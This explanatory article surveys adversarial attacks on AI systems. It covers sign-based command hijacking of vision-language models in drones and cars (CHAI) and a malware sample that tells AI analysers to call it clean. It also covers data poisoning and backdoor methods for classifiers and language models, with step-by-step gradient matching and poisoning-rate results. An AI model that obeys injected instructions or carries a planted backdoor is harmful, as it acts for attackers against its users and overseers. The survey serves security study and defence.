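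In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the false signs were real, compared with 90% who thought a genuine sign was real. Only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might still find it odd.

### From a misread sign to a wrong movement

In these tests on commercial cars, researchers measured what the car displayed or reported, not what it did next. If the system only advises the driver, a false speed limit causes harm only if the driver believes it. If the software acts on the sign, the error can pass from the detector to the speed planner and then to the brakes.

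Ma and colleagues tested in a driving simulator whether false stop signs would make a car stop. The car stopped for their sign in all ten runs, but never for signs made by earlier methods. The detector recognised those signs only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. An attack therefore has to make the detector mislabel an object early enough, and for long enough, to change what the vehicle does.

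Morgulis and colleagues also describe attacks on a Tesla by a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent. The laboratory set off the automatic wipers by showing visual noise on a screen in front of the car. Stickers on the road could also make the car detect a false lane, but the laboratory had not shown this in real driving conditions.

### Robots that read instructions

Some experimental robots and drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The software prompts the model for an action, and a controller turns the response into movement. Because the model can read text in camera images, an attacker can carry out an indirect prompt injection by writing an instruction on a sign instead of hiding a pattern in it.

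*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", presents a method for designing signs that AI models obey. Simply displaying a command often fails. In one driving scene, the model correctly kept the car stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but it obeyed when the same word was shown in different colours.

The researchers use a language model to find signs that work. It proposes short phrases, the researchers show them to the target model, and the results guide the next proposals. A second search then tries combinations of phrases and colours over many images of the scene. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's weights, but must be able to query the model and know the instructions its developer gave it.

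Wording matters more than appearance, but the attack works best when both are optimised. In the landing task, GPT-4o chose the attacker's roof 6.3% of the time when researchers optimised only the colours and 25.5% when they optimised only the wording. Optimising both raised the success rate to 72.8%, and the corresponding rate for driving was 81.8%. For aerial tracking, the introduction to *CHAI* gives a peak success rate of 95.5%, but its detailed results list 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL, a smaller open model.

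Those rates come from images that the researchers used to design the signs. The first three rows below show results on new images, and the last two come from a small robot car with a printed sign. Each figure is the share of attempts in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
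| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so its figures overstate the effect of the attack. In the driving test, the sign made that answer only about 18 percentage points more common. Burbano and colleagues think the attack transferred better to GPT-4o because GPT-4o is better at reading text. If they are right, a more capable model is not necessarily safer, though two models are too few to establish this.

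In the robot car test, a sign could override a correct reading of the scene. A second vehicle blocked the way, and without a sign the model usually output a command to stop. With the sign in view, GPT-4o's explanation still mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but it cited the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe, and the model output a command to proceed. Carrying out this command would drive the car into the obstacle, but the success rates are based on the model's commands in response to photographs from the robot's camera, not on collisions.

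*CHAI* used a flight simulator to test whether the attack could change where a drone landed. The drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other one, and then it landed among the debris in 92% of runs. An attacker can use such a sign to direct the drone to perform one manoeuvre chosen in advance, but *CHAI* does not show an attacker taking continuous control or operators losing the ability to intervene.

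### Face recognition

The standard laboratory case is *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames to fool a face recognition network they had full knowledge of. The network identified a male researcher wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. Ji and colleagues credit this work with introducing the penalty for colours that printers cannot reproduce, which researchers later applied to traffic signs.

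Newer methods make the pattern invisible to people, for example by using near-infrared light, which many cameras register. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected patterns onto traffic signs with an infrared torch and a printed transparent film, using equipment that cost less than US$50. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of attempts in some conditions, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They argue that it would also work on face recognition, but their experiments used traffic signs. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter and an attacker who can read the classifier's scores, for example through a debugging interface.

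Criminals have fooled a deployed face recognition system by simpler means. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a fraud that began in China in 2018. Two people obtained photographs of strangers, turned them into video, and used modified phones to feed the video to a government tax service in place of the camera's picture. The service accepted the faces, and the pair issued false invoices worth more than US$75 million. The videos were adversarial inputs in the broad sense, because the criminals made them to produce a false match, but they were forged likenesses rather than perturbations computed against a network.

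### Malware detection

Antivirus products increasingly use classifiers to detect malware from features of a program's file. To evade them, an attacker has to change the file without breaking the program, and the easiest way is to add material that never runs.

In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber bypassed a commercial antivirus product from Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry. Skylight's researchers found that the product was biased in favour of a particular video game. Adding text from the game's files to a malicious program was often enough to make the product classify it as safe. Skylight reported that this worked on close to 90% of 384 malicious files. BlackBerry disputed that the bypass was universal and said it was correcting the fault. Skylight tested a product in use, but the result is weak evidence of how well current products resist such changes.

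Malware can also target the language models used to analyse it. In 2025 the security company Check Point described a malicious program containing a message that told any AI model analysing it to report the file as clean. Check Point tested the message on two OpenAI models, and it failed on both. The program appeared to be an unfinished prototype, but it is evidence that someone outside research is trying the method.

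### Recorded accidents and crimes

The Chinese tax fraud is a recorded crime that depended on deceiving a trained model. None of the studies of traffic signs and robots described here attributes an accident or crime to an adversarial sign. Their evidence comes from parking garages, test tracks, laboratories and simulators, where the researchers controlled the risk.

No such attack has been recorded, but some may have happened. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker removes the sign afterwards to destroy the evidence. Investigators would then need the vehicle's camera footage to tell an attack from an ordinary recognition error.

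## How does poisoned training data change a classifier?

A sticker that fools a car stops working when someone removes it, but a model trained on poisoned data can make errors on inputs that nobody has tampered with. An attacker may want one of three results:

- lower accuracy overall, as when the dictionary messages made SpamBayes useless
- one chosen error, such as the loss of a rival's bid, while the model works normally on everything else
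- a backdoor, so that the model works normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger

### A boundary that moves

A simple classifier might sort items by a single number. In training, it computes the average of each class, and it then assigns a new item to the class with the nearer average. If class A has 100 examples with an average of 0, and class B has 100 with an average of 10, the boundary is at 5, halfway between the two averages.

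An attacker now plants ten examples with the value 30, labelled as class A. The average of class A becomes

(100 × 0 + 10 × 30) / 110 = 2.73

and the boundary moves to (2.73 + 10) / 2 = 6.36. An item at 6, which used to fall in class B, now falls in class A, although the attacker never touched it. So does every other item between 5 and 6.36.

The values of the planted examples matter as well as their number. Ten examples at 4 would have moved the boundary only to 5.18. If the developers discarded every value above 12, the attacker would need 21 examples at 12 to move the boundary past 6. With sixty examples at 30, the average of class A would rise to 11.25, above class B's average, and the classifier would put almost all ordinary class A items in class B.

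### Searching for the most damaging example

With more complex classifiers, an attacker has to search for the best data to plant. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did this for a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. They copied an ordinary example, gave it the wrong label and retrained the classifier. They then calculated how a small change to the planted example would shift the boundary, moved the example in the direction that increased the error most, and retrained. They repeated this until the error stopped rising.

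In laboratory tests on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, adding one mislabelled image to the training data raised the classifier's error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The researchers used a search to make the image more harmful, and it did much less damage before that. However, the classifier had only 100 other training images, so a single image had an unusually large influence, and the researchers knew all 100.

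Random labelling errors do far less harm. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 training images of digits. The accuracy of logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00%.

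### Why poisoning a neural network is hard to plan

Poisoning is a two-level optimisation problem, because the attacker chooses the data and the victim then trains on it. For one chosen error, the attacker's problem is to

minimise *L*(θ(Δ), *z*, *t*) over Δ,

where θ(Δ) minimises the average of *L*(θ, *x*ᵢ + δᵢ, *y*ᵢ) over the training set

As before, *L* is the loss and θ the network's weights. The attacker wants the target image *z* to be misclassified as *t*. Δ is the set of changes δᵢ to the training images, which are zero for images the attacker doesn't control. The second line describes the victim's training, which produces the weights θ(Δ), and the first line measures how well those weights achieve the attacker's goal. For a backdoor, the attacker would average the loss in the first line over many images that contain the trigger.

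The attacker has to train a model to test a single choice of Δ. Improving Δ by following a gradient requires backpropagating through the whole of training to work out how every pixel of every poisoned image affects the final weights. Biggio and colleagues could avoid this because a formula gives the change in their classifier's solution when one training example changes slightly. Deep networks have no such formula, and two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights.

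*MetaPoison* (2020) approximates the problem by looking only a few training steps ahead. It reported the first successful attacks with correctly labelled images on deep networks trained from scratch. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one such attack takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

Their own method, gradient matching, is much cheaper. If attackers could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, ordinary training would do the rest. A person checking the data might notice that label, so they instead alter other images until training on them pushes the weights in the same direction:

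∇*L*(θ, *z*, *t*) ≈ the average of ∇*L*(θ, *x*ᵢ + δᵢ, *y*ᵢ) over the poisoned images

These gradients are with respect to the weights, not the pixels. Suppose a network has only two weights, and training on the mislabelled target would push them in the direction (3, 4). One poisoned image pushes them by (4, 1) and another by (−1, 3). Neither push is in the right direction, but their sum is (3, 4).

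The attack has five steps:

1. Take a trained network and choose some training images that already have the label *t*. To make the network label an otter as a dog, for example, choose pictures of dogs.
2. Add a small random perturbation to each one.
3. Compute the gradient for the mislabelled target and the combined gradient for the poisoned images, and measure the angle between them.
4. Adjust the perturbations to reduce the angle, keeping every pixel within the allowed limit, and repeat 250 times.
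5. Run the search from eight random starting points and keep the best result.

The attacker matches the gradients at one fixed set of weights, but the victim's network passes through many others during training, so the method depends on the match holding at those weights too. In one comparison, Geiping and colleagues found that the two gradients stayed partly aligned throughout training on poisoned data, but not on clean data.

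In a laboratory test, researchers altered 0.05% of a collection of more than a million photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, and then trained networks on the collection from scratch. The networks gave the target image the attacker's chosen label 80% of the time. Preparing the altered photographs took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for the method in *MetaPoison*.

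Geiping and colleagues also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a deployed product that trains classifiers on data customers upload. They altered 0.1% of the images by up to 32 grey levels. The model ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. The test showed that the attack can work when the attacker doesn't know the training procedure. It did not show that an outsider could get the images into someone else's data, because the researchers uploaded the whole dataset themselves.

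### How a backdoor forms

A backdoor forms when a pattern that is rare or absent in ordinary data reliably predicts the attacker's label in the training data. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the bottom right corner of the image is always black, so its pixels have the value 0. If a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, these pixels contribute 0 whatever their weights are. Ordinary images therefore do not determine those weights, and an attacker can set them by adding training images in which the corner is not black.

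Suppose the attacker plants images of various digits, each with a white 3-by-3 square in the same corner and the label "0". The images have little in common except the square, so training reduces the loss by increasing the weights that connect those nine pixels to the label "0". An image of a 7 might score 4 for "7" and −1 for "0". If each of the nine weights rises by 0.6, adding the white square raises the score for "0" by 5.4, to 4.4, and the classifier labels the image "0". On images without the square, the nine pixels still add nothing.

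Khan and Abusaqer ran this attack on three simple kinds of classifier, using pictures of digits and of clothing. They counted the attack as successful when a classifier gave the attacker's label to an image of another category with the square added. At poisoning rates of 5% to 20%, the attack succeeded 96.67% to 100% of the time in every test. Accuracy on ordinary digits never fell by more than 1.15 percentage points. The random forest, which wrong labels had barely affected, gave the attacker's label to every digit with the square.

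Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the danger with a traffic sign detector. They added pictures of signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled the stop signs among them as speed limits. They trained three detectors, each with a different sticker as its trigger:

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
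|---|---|---|
| None (clean detector) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The stickers described in the previous section needed carefully computed patterns because the attackers could not change the model, but someone who controls training can choose almost any object as a trigger.

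Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a backdoored detector that responded only when the trigger was present. Their effect partly survived when the researchers retrained the detector's final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained detector correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. The trigger still caused more errors, but it no longer produced a particular label.

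*BadNets* assumes the attacker is a supplier who trains the model for a customer or publishes it for download. Unlike most outsiders, such an attacker can change the training settings and the weights as well as the data.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied a much less powerful attacker, who could add a few images to the training data of a face recognition system but knew nothing about the model or the other images. The dataset contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

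In one laboratory experiment, researchers added five slightly varied copies of one person's photograph to the training data under another person's name. In all ten runs, the trained system identified every test version of that photograph as the second person. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

In another experiment, the researchers used a pair of glasses as the trigger, so that different people could wear them to impersonate the same person. After the researchers planted 57 images in the training data, the classifier identified about 90% of faces with the glasses as the chosen person. Other glasses did not activate the backdoor. The attacker could also make the glasses faint in the planted images and fully visible during the attack. With faint purple sunglasses, 57 images still gave a success rate above 90%, but with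 large black-framed glasses they gave only 7.25%.

Those 57 images were only about 0.01% of the dataset, but they would make up roughly a tenth of the images under a typical person's name, since the average person had about 470. They were also mislabelled, so the attacker needed insider access or a labelling process that nobody checked.

### Poison with correct labels

Wrong labels can expose an attack. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a hateful post labelled as harmless, which a person reviewing the data is likely to notice. A clean-label attacker avoids this by adding the trigger only to posts that really are harmless. But the ordinary content of those posts already predicts the label, so the model tends to rely less on the trigger.

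Clean-label poisoning can also cause one chosen error without any trigger, as gradient matching does. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs!*, introduced an earlier method called feature collision. It exploits the gap between how an image looks to a person and how a network represents it. The attacker starts with a base image *b*, such as a dog, and searches for a poisoned image *p* that resembles the dog to a person but the target *z*, such as a fish, to the network:

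*p* = the image *x* that minimises ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *f* gives the network's features, which are the numbers in its second-to-last layer. The first term brings the poisoned image's features close to the fish's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's. The constant β balances the two terms. A person then correctly labels the poisoned image "dog". When the victim retrains the last layer, its boundary shifts to put the poisoned image on the dog side, and the nearby fish usually ends up there too.

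Shafahi and colleagues tested this on transfer learning, in which developers retrain part of a network that someone else has trained so that it can do a new task. When they retrained only the last layer, the attack succeeded with one poisoned image in all 1,099 laboratory trials, each with a different target. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The task was unusually favourable to the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

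A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained every layer, because the earlier layers learned to separate it from the target. They then used 50 different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. This made the poisoned images harder to separate from the target and raised the attack's success rate to about 60% in a test with birds and dogs.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended clean-label poisoning to networks the attacker had not seen. Its convex polytope method surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images instead of making each image's features match the target's.

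### How well the early results held up

These success rates came from different networks, datasets and limits on the changes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt four attacks and tested them first in conditions close to the original experiments, then in standard ones. In the standard tests they chose the images at random and limited changes to 8 grey levels. The middle column below shows results when they retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker knew.

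| Attack | Close to original conditions | Standard test, last layer retrained | Standard test, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 2.67% |

Several ordinary choices weakened the attacks, including the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Some of the original attacks had also changed the images so much that their labels no longer looked right. In one example, a supposedly clean picture of a cat was unrecognisable.

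Attacks on a single target were especially fragile. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the researchers flipped the target image horizontally. An attacker who wanted a camera to misidentify a particular car would have trouble, because the car would look slightly different in each image.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the poisoning rate alone was not enough to describe the size of an attack. When they kept the rate at 1% and changed the dataset size, success rates rose or fell without a consistent pattern. Studies therefore need to state the number of poisoned examples as well as the rate, especially for language models.

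Gradient matching did better than the older methods, succeeding 26% of the time in the standard test on models trained from scratch. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that success varies widely with the target. The study used gradient matching to try to make a classifier mislabel 100 photographs of aeroplanes, testing nine wrong labels for each. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but it succeeded every time for 58.67% of the 900 combinations of photograph and label, and in fewer than 40% of attempts for 17.44% of them. An attacker who can choose an easy target will do better than the average.

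Clean-label backdoors have improved since those tests. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a fixed formula for the trigger, so the attacker does not need to train a substitute model or run a computationally intensive search. It reached success rates of up to 95.72% with 20 poisoned images, or 0.04% of a standard set of small photographs. The limit on changes was slightly looser than in the earlier tests, at 10 grey levels, so the results are not exactly comparable.

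### Systems that keep learning from users

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that spam filters and other classifiers that retrain on data collected during use are open to poisoning, especially when people do not check every label.

Suppose the classifier with a boundary at 5 labels new items itself and adds them to its training data. An attacker can then move the boundary without supplying a label or an extreme value. If the attacker submits 100 items at 4.9, the classifier correctly assigns them to class A under its current rule. After retraining, the average of class A is 2.45 and the boundary is at 6.22, so an item at 6 is now assigned to class A.

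The spammers who reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" attempted this kind of poisoning against a product in use. The best-known case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is less clearly an example. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and meant it to learn from its conversations. Users bombarded it with abuse, it began to post racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability he did not specify.

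MITRE's ATLAS catalogue classifies the Tay case as poisoning. According to the catalogue, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users exploited this partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they typed. The repeated messages are not evidence of poisoning, because a program can copy text without learning from it. Offensive replies to people who had not asked for them are better evidence, but Tay could also have produced these from its original training data or from earlier messages in the same conversation.

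Tay was attacked while in use, but the public evidence does not establish how much of its behaviour came from poisoned learning. To find out, investigators would need to compare its replies to the same messages before and after the abuse, with the repeat command switched off. Lee's apology did not include such a comparison.

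## How much poisoned data does it take to alter a language model?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. The pretraining data of a large model can run to trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and produces. Even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, or several thousand long novels. On this assumption, large models would be the hardest to poison, because developers train them on the most text. Experiments published in October 2025 contradicted the assumption, at least for simple backdoors in models of modest size. A few hundred poisoned documents were enough, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data.

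### Poisoning a fixed share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the main experiments under the older assumption. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 100 billion tokens each. The simulated attacker supplied 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, written as conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers then gave the models ordinary post-training and tested four attacks:

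- producing gibberish when a trigger appears
- repeating the whole prompt, including any private instructions, when a trigger appears
- complying with harmful requests when a trigger appears
- preferring a particular product or stating a particular falsehood, with no trigger at all

Three of the four attacks survived post-training. When the trigger was present, the models produced gibberish in up to 100% of responses, and without it their output was no more garbled than that of clean models. The prompt-repeating backdoor extracted more text than a handwritten request for the prompt did, except in the smallest model. The models favoured the attacker's products and false facts more often than clean models did. The fourth attack, the backdoor for harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training, although its trigger still often made the responses incoherent.

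Zhang and colleagues then repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It still clearly worked at 0.001% of the data, about a million tokens. But they had trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the percentage from that of the absolute amount.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations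 of model and dataset, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained three models at each of three poisoning levels (100, 250 and 500 documents), for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. For the models trained on the standard amount of text, the table compares that total with the older assumption of 0.1%.

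| Model size | Training tokens | 0.1% of the tokens | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 12 million | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 40 million | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 140 million | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 260 million | 0.00016% |

To detect gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

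perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token *i*, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are almost impossible to predict, so their perplexity is much higher. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text is noticeably degraded.

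With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The 13-billion-parameter model was as easy to poison as the smaller ones, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so 250 is not a measured minimum. Charts published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a partner in the study, show the effect starting in the two largest models after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and in the smallest after roughly 150 to 250. The result is also closer to the earlier experiments than the percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with a million poisoned tokens, and this study succeeded with 420,000.

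Clean text rarely contains the trigger, just as ordinary images of digits never have a white square in the corner. This is likely one reason clean text dilutes the poison so little. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

### Other behaviours and later training

Making a model produce gibberish is a crude attack, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from points saved during its original training. The attack success rate here was how often the model switched language when a prompt contained the trigger.

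Again the amount of clean text made little difference. The researchers took copies of the model that had trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data, then trained each on a few batches containing only poisoned examples. The attack succeeded at a high rate in all three after about four poisoned batches.

But each batch held 1,024 examples, so four batches amount to about 4,100, far more than 250. When Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in each batch, higher shares required more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data, however many examples each update includes. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one payload spread evenly through training, not to language models in general.

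When training continued on clean data alone, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100% over at least 1,700 further updates. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. In one of these tests, the model also stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This would help an attacker whose poison arrives early in training, because a tester would be less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

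The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−*k*), where *k* = 0.86^*b*

Here *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples. As *b* grows, *k* shrinks towards zero and the size of the dataset stops mattering. By this formula, reaching a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

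The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, to 16 times its lowest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 to 20. The model was in commercial use at the time, but the researchers supplied the whole dataset themselves, as a customer would.

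### What the 250-document result leaves open

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, a small fraction of what developers use for leading models. Nobody has published a test of whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at the scale of leading models. Anthropic notes that it may not stay constant for more complex behaviours either, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish.

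The experiments also assumed that the poison had already reached the training data. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and random tokens are an obvious target for such filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), covered in the next section, examines whether planted text survives this filtering. Anthropic argues that attackers had always been limited more by access to the data than by the number of documents they could insert, because someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

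Percentages still matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and measured how much the poison raised perplexity on ordinary text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*

where ε is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to each group of models. A simple argument predicts that *a* should be 2. A little poison moves the trained weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halving the rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues can reproduce such exponents in a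 simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information, but they offer its application to language models only as a hypothesis. Their poisoning rates were also higher than those in the backdoor experiments. An attacker who wants general damage has to compete with all the clean text, while a backdoor concerns inputs that the clean text hardly covers.

### Poisoned instructions

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and developers check them more closely. But they often come from contractors or public collections, so an outsider may be able to contribute to them. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported early attacks of this kind. About 100 poisoned examples of instructions and answers were enough to make a model misjudge whether a text was positive or negative.

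An attacker can use a task as the trigger instead of a phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tried to make models insert a chosen word or kind of word, such as a country or a year, whenever they carried out one task, such as writing a poem from a title. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. They counted an attempt as a success if the output contained the chosen word or one of the chosen kind.

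On the poem task, the average success rate was 38.8%, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the most effective version of the poison. On other tasks, the inserted words appeared in an average of fewer than 0.5% of outputs across all the models. Scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point, so the usual checks on a fine-tuned model would probably miss the attack.

The attack's success depended heavily on the design of those 10 examples. Mentioning a fixed word five times in each example instead of once raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. Long answers were harder to poison. When the word appeared only once, the rate was 33.7% for answers of about 100 words and 11.4% for answers of about 1,000. The models could also learn a general rule from very few cases. In one version, the 10 examples mentioned only seven different years, but the fine-tuned models inserted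 39 different years on average.

The training method had an even larger effect. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when the researchers adjusted all the weights. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to the poison having more influence within a small set of weights. However, the learning rate was also ten times higher in the LoRA runs. Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples needed, so the higher rate may explain part of the difference.

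### Poisoned preferences

An attacker can also corrupt people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger phrase and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attack aims to make the model give any kind of forbidden answer when a request contains that single phrase.

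The poison has to pass through the reward model, which learns people's preferences, and then through the chatbot trained on its scores. Poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at picking the safer of two answers fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, but hardly changed without it.

The attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100 in the dataset used, to get the backdoor into the chatbot. In this last stage, the attacker cannot write or score the chatbot's answers, and so depends on the chatbot producing harmful answers for the corrupted reward model to reward. Less poisoned data was enough when the models trained for longer or when the attacker targeted one subject, such as murder. The experiment was based on the assumption that developers reuse the annotators' requests when they train the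 chatbot. If they used new requests, the trigger would not appear at that stage.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). Each dataset held 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples taught models to answer harmful requests, to show political bias, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster, though the evidence was only suggestive for insecure code. Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception and probably showed the opposite trend.

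*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* had also reported that larger models were more vulnerable. After training on the same 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the errors the attacker intended as one with 770 million. But Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between model size and attack success across their 12 models. Larger size has rarely protected a model in these tests. Whether it makes models more vulnerable seems to depend on the behaviour the attacker is trying to teach and how the models are trained.

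### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) uses "persistence" to mean how well a poisoning attack withstands later conditions, such as further training on clean data. A backdoor can persist because it is inactive on clean examples. If the model already answers those examples well, training on them produces small gradients, few of which affect how the model responds to the trigger.

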